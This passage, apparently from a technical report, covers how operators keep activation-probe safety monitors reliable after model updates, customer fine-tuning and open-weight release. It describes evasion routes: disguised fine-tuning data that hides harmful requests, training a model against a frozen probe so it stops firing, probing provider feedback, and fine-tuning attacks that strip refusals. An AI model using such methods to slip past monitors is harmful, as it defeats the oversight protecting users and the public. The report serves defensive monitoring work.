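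Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from their base-model updates. It caught 92% of the failed thresholds and cleared 90% of the sound ones. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts scored above the threshold before and after the update worked about as well as the formula, catching 94% of the failures and clearing 89% of the sound thresholds, so most operators could use this simpler method.

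Neither method can detect a weakened signal, because both use only harmless prompts. In the last row of the first table, the harmless scores haven't changed, so R is 1 even though detection has fallen by half. An operator also needs to test the probe on harmful prompts after each update. If the true detection rate is 75%, a test with 200 harmful prompts will usually measure it to within about 6 percentage points. The operator can reuse old prompts, since an update doesn't change whether a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful.

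### Recalibration

The easiest repair is recalibration, which changes only the threshold. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model, sorts the probe's scores and sets the threshold so that the target share of prompts score at or above it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The operator needs to have kept the prompts, because their scores from the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

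In the nine results from Shire and Kim's base-model updates, recalibration on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Recalibration doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, however. For the Mistral chat model in the first row of the table, detection fell from 79.1% at the old threshold to 35.1% at the new one, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. For the other models, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

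A threshold from 1,000 prompts can be on target on average and still be wrong in a particular case. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples an operator needs:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p),

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the relative error the operator will accept. To get within a quarter of a 1% target, the operator needs 6,400 harmless prompts, and for a 0.1% target it needs 64,000. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, r is 0.63, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

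Very small samples are nearly useless for setting a threshold. In one test of monitors for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) had 23 independent harmless examples for calibration and concluded that they were too few to support even a 10% false-positive target. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be about a 9% chance that none of the 23 would trigger an alarm.

Recalibration also cannot make up for a probe that was never good enough. On two other benchmarks, Gao's monitors had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds set for 5% false positives they detected only 64.2% and 71.9% of the positive cases.

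The stored prompts must also resemble the service's own traffic. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate using harmless prompts from a dataset about prompt injection, then tested it on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. The probes flagged about 31% of them. When they instead set the threshold using half of XSTest's safe prompts, the false-positive rate on the other half was close to 5%. The hospital would therefore do better to calibrate on its doctors' questions than on general harmless prompts.

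An average over all traffic can hide the same problem. In Shire and Kim's tests, the overall false-positive rate rose by only about a fifth after the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts. An operator whose users often ask about sensitive subjects should measure the false-positive rate on those requests separately.

Some services use several thresholds, as Google's cascade does. Berlin, who works on security software at Cisco, converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which a threshold of 0.3 always gives a 1% false-positive rate and a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.1%. The operator recalculates the conversion for each release, so the rest of the system can keep its thresholds. In a test on credit-card fraud, these thresholds gave rates of 1.02% and 0.10% on new data. Berlin didn't test the method on activation probes, but it requires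 only scores from harmless examples.

An operator without stored prompts could use unlabelled live traffic to reset the threshold. If the old threshold flagged the top 2% of requests, the operator could choose a new one that also flags the top 2%. This works only if the share of harmful requests stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, the additional harmful requests accounted for most of the fixed number of alarms. The new threshold was far too high, and on one of the two datasets, detection fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

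### Realignment

If the update has made the probe's ranking worse, the operator can try realignment, which converts the new model's activations into ones that the old probe can read. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and records the pairs of activations, x_old and x_new. It then finds a matrix A that brings A·x_new as close as possible to x_old, and computes the score as

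w·(A·x_new) + b.

This adds almost no computation per request. Because w·(A·x_new) equals (Aᵀw)·x_new, the operator can compute the new coefficients Aᵀw once and use them like any other linear probe's. However, the operator must keep the old model, or its activations for a set of prompts, until the repair is finished.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, update, layer and probe. In 105 of them the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The personal-information probes, which fine-tuning had damaged most, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmful-request probes returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the probes got much worse, so the improvement depends on matching the two models.

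The score of 111 out of 111 depends on a lenient rule. Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUC or brings the AUC above 0.70. The recovered AUCs are much better than this minimum, but they don't show whether the old threshold works. Duan's report that none of the 111 probes needed its scores recalibrated doesn't show this either, because it rests on the same AUC rule.

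Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate after realignment with two kinds of map. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large coefficients, while orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. The false-positive rate was more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 comparisons with the ridge map, and in 13 of the 27 with the Procrustes map. The AUCs in these tests had hardly fallen before realignment, so there was little ranking to restore. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore set the threshold again afterwards, using harmless prompts that have gone through both the new model and the map.

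The operator has to control the set of prompts used for a repair, because anyone who can add chosen prompts to it may be able to subvert the repair.

### Moving a probe to a different model

An operator may replace its model with one from another company, and the new model's activation vectors may have a different length. Alpman and Altun's successful transfers between models used Procrustes maps fitted on only 600 unlabelled sentences.

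A map that fits the activations more closely doesn't necessarily transfer the probe better. Ridge regression and small neural networks matched the other model's activations more closely than Procrustes did, but their transferred probes had a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. The flexible maps mainly fit the directions in which ordinary sentences vary most and shrink the others, some of which a harmfulness probe may depend on. Procrustes is a rotation, which preserves lengths, so it doesn't shrink them. This shrinkage might also help explain why Shire and Kim's ridge maps missed the target more often, though Shire and Kim didn't establish the cause.

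Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, design the probe to be portable from the start. They describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. If g(x) is the model's activation for prompt x, joined together across all layers, the coordinate for anchor aᵢ is

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) ).

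With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 coordinates, whatever its size. The operator can move the probe to a new model just by running the anchors through that model. In tests on two Qwen models, Bakker and Louizos also found that fine-tuning harmed these probes less than ordinary ones.

Safety probes gave mixed results when moved to other models. Within a pool of six models, the average AUC for detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts fell from 0.949 to 0.864. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the pool, it was only 0.575, although this estimate is very uncertain because the model gave few unsafe answers. The evidence is clearer for a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem correctly. Transferred to GPT-OSS, it scored 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785, so the model's activations did contain information that the transferred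 probe did not detect.

At a fixed false-positive rate, the losses were larger than one would expect from the AUCs. Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches on XSTest at a 5% false-positive rate. Their Procrustes probes detected 81.1% of unsafe prompts, and the best anchor-based version detected 40.6%. A probe of the same type trained on the target model detected 86.0%. Alpman and Altun were comparing a rival method with their own, but they confirmed that the anchor-based probes worked well on the models those probes were trained on.

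Even a successful transfer may save little labelling. On XSTest, Alpman and Altun's transferred probe was no better than the best probe trained on about four labelled examples from the new model. On three other tasks, matching the transferred probe took 19, 21 and 57 examples. Alpman and Altun recommend transferring a probe mainly when the original training prompts are unavailable, for instance because a company has deleted them or can't share them.

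### Refitting with labelled examples

If the operator still has the labelled prompts, it can run them through the new model and fit a new probe. This is the most thorough repair, because the new probe can use whatever the new model's activations contain. It also takes less work than it sounds when the labels describe the prompts, since those labels remain correct. If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as sycophancy, the operator has to collect new ones.

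Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied how many labels a new probe needs. They trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. For the task of telling true statements from false ones, they described the error E, defined as 1 − AUC, with the formula

E(N, D) = E_min + (0.5 − E_min) × B / (B + D√N).

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E_min is the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of that size. For Qwen2.5 models and a multi-layer probe like Anthropic's, E_min is about 0.15 × N^(−0.22) and B is 3,400.

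For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. For a 72-billion-parameter model, it predicts 0.82 with 1,000 labels and 0.92 with 10,000. The formula's typical error was 0.03, so these estimates are rough, but larger models clearly need fewer labels to reach the same AUC.

Wu and Wei deliberately made their tasks difficult by using pairs of examples that differ in only a few words. On several publicly available safety datasets, a simple probe came close to its best AUC with 32 labels. The number of labels needed for refitting therefore depends heavily on what the probe has to detect and how subtle the distinction is.

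Refitting the probe can't restore lost information or make up for narrow training examples, and the refitted probe needs a new threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting usually changed the AUC by less than 0.01, so it would have added little to what recalibration had already achieved.

### Whether probes must be retrained

An operator should test a probe again after every model update, but often doesn't have to retrain it. Wu and Wei write that the probe "must be retrained" each time a developer releases a new model, but the evidence supports only the weaker rule. None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had lost much of its ranking ability, and recalibration fixed the false-positive rate wherever they tried it. Fine-tuning damaged the ranking more in Duan's experiments, but realignment restored it without labels. Dingeto, whose probes also recovered after realignment, recommends an explicit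 recalibration procedure for any probe that monitors a model still in training.

Some updates require a new probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training a model against a frozen probe moved the activations across the probe's boundary. Newly fitted probes could still detect the harmful content, but their coefficients pointed up to about 90 degrees away from the original direction. After a rotation that large, no threshold on the old probe would help much.

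Whether a probe must be refitted after every model update or only some may not matter much to a developer that has kept its labelled prompts. Running a few thousand prompts through the new model and fitting another linear probe takes little compute, and the developer has to run many of those prompts anyway to test the old probe. The question matters more to the hospital, which may have downloaded a probe for cyberattacks without the attack prompts used to train it. The hospital can reset the alarm threshold using its own harmless prompts, but it can't refit the probe or measure whether it still detects attacks unless someone supplies harmful examples.

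All of these repairs start by running prompts through the updated model, so they require someone who has the new weights and is willing to do the work. A developer can repair the probes for its own releases and for the models it runs for customers, but not for a version that someone has fine-tuned privately, which it may not know exists. The developer could make the job easier for the hospital by publishing a set of harmless prompts and a program that recalibrates the probe automatically, but somebody at the hospital would still have to run the program after each fine-tune and check the results.

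## When customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers

Suppose the hospital uploads its medical notes to a hosted fine-tuning service instead of downloading an open model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the provider still runs the model and its probe. The provider also knows when the weights changed and can read the new model's activations on every request.

The main remaining danger is that the probe may no longer fit the fine-tuned model. This is harder to manage than after one of the provider's own updates, because the customer chose the training data and may want the probe to fail. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a provider can detect an attack through a fine-tuning service and revoke the attacker's access. The provider can clearly revoke access, but whether it detects the attack depends on how well it monitors.

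### Where a probe can act

The provider can first screen the training data. It can run each uploaded example through the original model, where the probe still works, and reject the file or send it for review if the probe's scores are too high. This could catch a customer who uploads bomb-making instructions in plain language.

Screening training examples one at a time would miss harm that no single example reveals. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten benign examples led models to comply with 80.8% of harmful requests. OpenAI requires at least ten examples in a training file, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

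After training, the provider can run stored harmful and harmless prompts through the model before the customer uses it, to check whether the model still refuses the harmful ones and whether the probe still separates the two groups. If the probe has become less accurate, the provider can reset the threshold or fit a new probe. The provider has the labelled attack prompts needed for this, which a hospital with a downloaded probe would lack.

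However, the test covers only the kinds of prompts the provider thought of. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model may seem completely harmless during evaluation and reveal dangerous capabilities only under conditions known to the attacker.

An attacker who wants harmful answers has to send requests to the provider's server, which gives the provider another chance to detect misuse. A probe may catch requests that a text classifier misses. If the customer has trained the model to answer harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, the classifier may find nothing wrong with the text. But the model has to interpret a request to answer it, so its activations probably contain the request's real meaning. The provider could also ask the fine-tuned model whether a request is harmful, but the customer's training may have made its answers unreliable.

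### A test with disguised training data

The 2025 study tested this idea by building a benchmark, CIFR, with two kinds of customer. Some fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins. Others upload training data that looks harmless but teaches the model to answer harmful requests in disguised text. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on each dataset. This model's weights are public, but it stood in for one that a provider keeps on its own servers. Smaller models reasoned too poorly in disguised text for the attack to work well, so the threat may grow as models improve.

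The researchers trained one linear probe on layer 32 activations at the last token of the input. The activations came from eight fine-tuned versions of the model, four ordinary and four trained on disguised data. The researchers tested the probe on new prompts for these versions and on other versions not used to train it. Those other versions included two trained on data with new variants of the same disguises and one trained on data with a different kind of disguise.

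The researchers compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation tool, a text classifier, and with a Claude model from October 2024. They also asked each fine-tuned model to judge the requests itself. They explicitly warned both Claude and the fine-tuned models about hidden messages in the instructions they gave them as monitors. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that each monitor detected.

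| Monitor | Four familiar disguises | New variant A | New variant B | New kind of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging requests itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The moderation tool missed almost everything, which is a problem for providers that rely on such text filters. The probe averaged 99.4% across the seven disguises, although it scored below the "over 99%" in the paper's abstract on variant A. Both language-model monitors did slightly better than the probe on two of the three new disguises.

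The probe's main advantage was in its worst-case result, which was 96.8%, compared with 87.4% for the fine-tuned model and 45.8% for the Claude model. An attacker can choose whichever disguise works best, so the worst case matters more than the average. A newer language model might do better than the 2024 one, but it would still cost far more to run than a probe.

The probe also worked well on new fine-tuned versions. The researchers chose its threshold in advance, so the results show that the threshold, as well as the ranking, held up on models the probe hadn't seen. Frozen probes trained on a single model often did worse after fine-tuning. Training on many fine-tuned versions at once may have led this probe to use patterns that most fine-tuning doesn't change.

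A probe trained only on undisguised requests detected disguised ones poorly. Adding one family of disguises to the training data improved detection sharply, and adding more families improved it further. A provider therefore can't assume that a probe made for its original model will protect its fine-tuning service. It may have to create malicious fine-tuned models itself and train the probe on their activations.

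However, all the disguised test requests were harmful, because the researchers didn't define harmless use of the maliciously trained models. A probe could therefore have done well by recognising disguised text rather than harm. The protein questions provide some reassurance, since they also contain unusual text and the probe classified at least 99.9% of those test sets correctly. A provider might be happy to flag all disguised text anyway, but the study can't show how often the probe would flag harmless disguised requests.

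The false-alarm rate for ordinary customers is also hard to estimate from the results. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on these customers' models, but the test sets mixed harmless requests with openly harmful ones, and the researchers describe the false-positive rates only as "low to moderate". The harmless prompts were mostly general instructions, exam questions and protein questions, so the hospital would still need to know how the probe scores questions about opioid doses.

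### Accidental drift and training against the monitor

The hospital's fine-tuning may disturb the probe, but the training doesn't reward the model for lowering the probe's score. An attacker wants to lower the scores of particular harmful requests, and a change in the activations aimed at doing so can move a score much further than an incidental change of the same size.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts an activation by a distance L in a space with d dimensions. If the direction of the shift is random, its typical component along the probe's direction is

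L / √d.

With d = 5,120, a random shift of length L typically has a component of about 0.014L along the probe's direction. A shift of the same length aimed directly against the probe has a component of L, so it changes the score about 72 times as much. Real fine-tuning isn't random, and in earlier tests, training on safety data moved harmless prompts closer to triggering the alarm. But there is no reason to expect accidental drift to be concentrated on the requests an attacker cares about, so a test on ordinary labelled prompts has a good chance of revealing it.

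Deliberately training a model against a monitor is more dangerous. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that after such training, a frozen probe can stop firing while a newly fitted one still separates the classes.

Customers of a hosted service are in a much weaker position than the researchers in that experiment, who built the probe's score into the training objective. A customer normally supplies examples and perhaps a few settings, without seeing the probe or the activations. Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer decides how to grade the model's answers, but the grader has no direct access to the probe's score. The customer would have to try different data and see what the provider blocks.

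Feedback from the provider makes such experiments easier. OpenAI tells customers which safety categories their model failed. Microsoft does too and, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, doesn't charge for a training run if the finished model fails. Honest customers need to know the failed categories to fix their data, but attackers can also learn from them. Repeated failures, however, give the provider a reason to investigate the account.

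A provider can respond to evasion by refitting the probe, but this requires labelled examples of what the attacker is doing. If the provider doesn't know the disguise, its stored prompts may not include any examples of it. The CIFR results on new disguises suggest that a probe trained on varied data can sometimes detect a disguise without such examples.

Using several probes might help too. The CIFR researchers fitted a probe, removed the information it used from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and later ones stayed above chance until about the 300th. Another probe might therefore catch a customer who evaded the first. This is speculative, because the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. They also hadn't trained the probe against another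 published type of attack, in which the model's answers look harmless.

### The cost of monitoring many customer models

Sharing one probe across all customers' models would take the least work. Even if the shared probe works, fine-tuning may have shifted its scores differently on each model, so the provider should check the threshold separately for each one.

Testing a separate probe for each customer is a bigger burden than storing it. A linear probe with 5,120 coefficients takes up about 20 kilobytes, so probes for 10,000 customers would need only about 200 megabytes. But under Berlin's rule, setting the false-positive rate to within a quarter of a 1% target takes 6,400 harmless prompts. At 500 tokens each, that is 3.2 million tokens for each model.

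A threshold test adds little to a busy customer's usage. Microsoft says hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which is more than a billion per customer on average. One test would add at most about 0.3% to that. But for a small customer who sends a few thousand requests a month, the test could cost as much as the service itself.

A provider could save money by testing on only 1,000 prompts. But with 1,000 customer models, around 50 would then have false-positive rates outside 0.4% to 1.6% by chance, and some of the affected customers would complain.

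One customer can also create many models. OpenAI lets customers use the checkpoints from a job's last three passes through the training data. Microsoft says that pausing a job on its service creates another version, which the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation. If the hospital retrained every month and used three checkpoints each time, the provider would have 36 versions to check in a year. It would also have to maintain probes for old base models for as long as customers' versions of them were running.

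The provider's own safety tests can also lead to disputes with customers. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed the safety tests although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. In another thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user complains that OpenAI rejected a training file in which its public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing. These are isolated reports, but a provider that added probe checks could expect more such disputes. Explaining every decision in detail would help attackers.

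### Limits on what a provider may inspect

Customers who upload medical notes or company secrets don't want the provider's staff to read them. Microsoft evaluates training data and finished models in private workspaces for each customer. The evaluation stores none of the data, only a verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses what it calls "zero operator access" for Bedrock, its service for running and fine-tuning models, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can examine it. Some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, according to AWS's *Data retention* page. AWS does this review itself and doesn't share the content with the developer, so a developer that supplied AWS with a probe couldn't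 read the flagged requests to find out which were false alarms.

Probes partly suit these restrictions, because software can compute a score without anyone reading the request. AWS already uses text classifiers this way for customised Amazon Nova models on SageMaker, another of its services. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated checks of both requests and answers, with no human review. But a probe is difficult to improve if nobody may look at its mistakes.

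Contracts can also restrict the use of customers' data to repair a probe. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab promises in its *Service Terms of Use* not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technologies, though it may use the content to provide the service. Using the hospital's requests to set the threshold for the hospital's own model might count as providing the service, but using them to train a probe for all customers would be harder to reconcile with the promise.

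### What the main services offered in late 2026

Hosted fine-tuning of the most capable closed models had become rare by late 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027, but can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

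OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini families. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown on October 23, 2026. It tests each fine-tuned version of the remaining models in 13 categories, such as violence and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

Other companies continued to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) expanded its training service for o4-mini in April. Microsoft screens training data before a job starts and simulates conversations with the finished model to check for harmful answers. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's Llama 3 models, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Tessl, a software company, reported after OpenAI's announcement that Google still offered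 managed fine-tuning of Gemini.

The checks that OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS describe work on text. These companies could add activation probes to the models they serve, and the CIFR results suggest these would catch some attacks that text filters miss. But customers can no longer fine-tune OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models through the services listed here, so fewer of the most dangerous cases should arise.

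### Downloading the fine-tuned model

All of this assumes that the provider keeps the finished weights. OpenAI's customers use their fine-tuned model through the company's API, by giving the model's ID. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that customers can't download models fine-tuned for the company's "serverless" service, in which Microsoft runs the servers.

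Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, Tinker, lets customers download the weights of models they fine-tune. The company's *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export the weights, merge them into a complete model or keep them as a LoRA adapter, and run either in vLLM. Customers can also publish them on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. The company's terms of January 2026 allow this for certain open models, but not for its own models unless it agrees in writing.

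A customer who downloads the weights becomes the operator of an open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab has the right to monitor use of Tinker, but no obligation to do so. If a customer exports a model without sending it any requests on Tinker, the company cannot run a probe on live use. It could still check the training data and the finished model before allowing the download, but a customer it turned away could fine-tune the same public weights elsewhere, unless the model was too large for them to handle.

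After the download, the company has to rely on its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, applies to weights that the company makes available and to modified versions of them. The policy may give the company grounds to act against a customer who misuses a model, but the company would have to learn of the misuse from someone else.

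## Safeguards for models that run on other people's hardware

A developer that gives its weights to other people can still affect how they use the model. It can prepare the weights before release so that every copy is harder to misuse. If only selected customers get the weights, it can also encrypt them and have secure hardware unlock them only for approved software. Both approaches can do part of a probe's job without the user's cooperation, but they fail in different ways.

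### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker can use fine-tuning to bring back knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but has to teach the model anything it never learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to learn as little as possible about subjects related to biological weapons. Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about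 8% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of hazardous biology that didn't list possible answers. Their other abilities didn't measurably suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't change their biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when they represent forbidden subjects.

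This is strong resistance compared with other safeguards, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. Casper and colleagues estimate that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than compute. The fairly harmless dataset they used for their attack belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an attacker would have to put into a dataset for it to work.

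OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

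These results are compatible. The same fact usually appears in many documents, so a model trained on half of them can still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of them and accepted losing many harmless ones too. The OpenAI comparison is rough, because the two models probably differed in other ways, but it suggests that a developer can't rely on merely reducing the amount of dangerous material.

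Developers of biological models already filter the training data of models they release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for the protein model ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability they recovered.

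### Filtering single tokens and suppressing a subject

Filtering whole documents is crude, since a news story about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the tokens that conveyed the unwanted knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

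In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step on some of the removed documents. Ordinary steps change the weights to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token, but this extra step changed them to increase it, a technique called gradient ascent.

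They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they also applied RMU to models whose training documents had already been filtered. RMU is an unlearning method that retrains a finished model so that its activations for the unwanted subject move towards a random vector. The table gives the number of tokens in millions.

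| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the attack 20 times as long as filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with model size. The attack was still very small, since training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on an H100.

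The token counts probably understate the protection, because a model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers before it can answer medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering, but no longer worse than the one with token filtering.

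Token counts from different studies aren't comparable. Document filtering withstood 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' tests and only 0.10 million here, but they used a larger model, a different subject and a question-answering test. Nobody has yet tried suppression on a model close to the size of Reflection's Beam.

### Information that the user supplies

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that non-experts would find hard unless they had the relevant scientific abstract, which would make the questions trivial. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the attacker had both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

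This matters because many models can now search the web. A filtered model might still be poor at researching the missing subject, since human experts find and judge sources better than novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

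A willing host can add a probe to a filtered model to catch some of these requests. Rathi and Radford found that linear probes could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A probe on a filtered model may therefore detect requests about the subject that was filtered out of the training data, but be less able to separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

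### Making refusals harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as using offensive language or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can comply with a criminal's request without having learned any specialist facts. Developers therefore have to train the model to refuse, and tamper-resistant training is meant to preserve the refusals when somebody fine-tunes the model.

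*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents one of the newest methods, PATCHER. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for many steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original weights, θ, to produce safe answers both with and without that change. The training minimises

L = α × E(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × E(θ),

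where E is the model's error in reproducing safe answers and α sets the balance between the two goals. The developer reuses δ for many steps before it simulates a new attack. Earlier methods simulated an attack for every step, so they could afford only short ones.

The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the finished model on three collections of harmful answers and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests. These are the results on AdvBench, one of their three sets of test requests:

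| Attacker's training data | Compliance after ordinary supervised training | Compliance after PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, PATCHER reduced harmful answers by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, but those figures come only from the attack with BeaverTails data. With Toxic-DPO, the reductions were between 6% and 38%. An attacker can choose the training data, so the weakest result is the most relevant.

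Older defences have done poorly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, using the most effective settings they could find for each attack. The attacks made every model comply with harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test by no more than a tenth. The defended model that resisted best, trained with a method called TAR, had lost more than half of its general score before it was attacked.

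Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some helped against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On a scale from 0 to 1, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B's answers after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the score only to 0.41. Hossain and colleagues didn't test PATCHER, which came out later.

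Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such defences often say they resist thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. In an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. EleutherAI argues in its announcement of *Deep Ignorance* that even refusal training could plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

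### Dual-use knowledge

Even perfect filtering would be a poor replacement for a probe in some fields. Filtering takes an ability away from everyone, whereas a probe estimates whether a particular request is harmful. A hosted service can also combine the probe's score with information about the customer.

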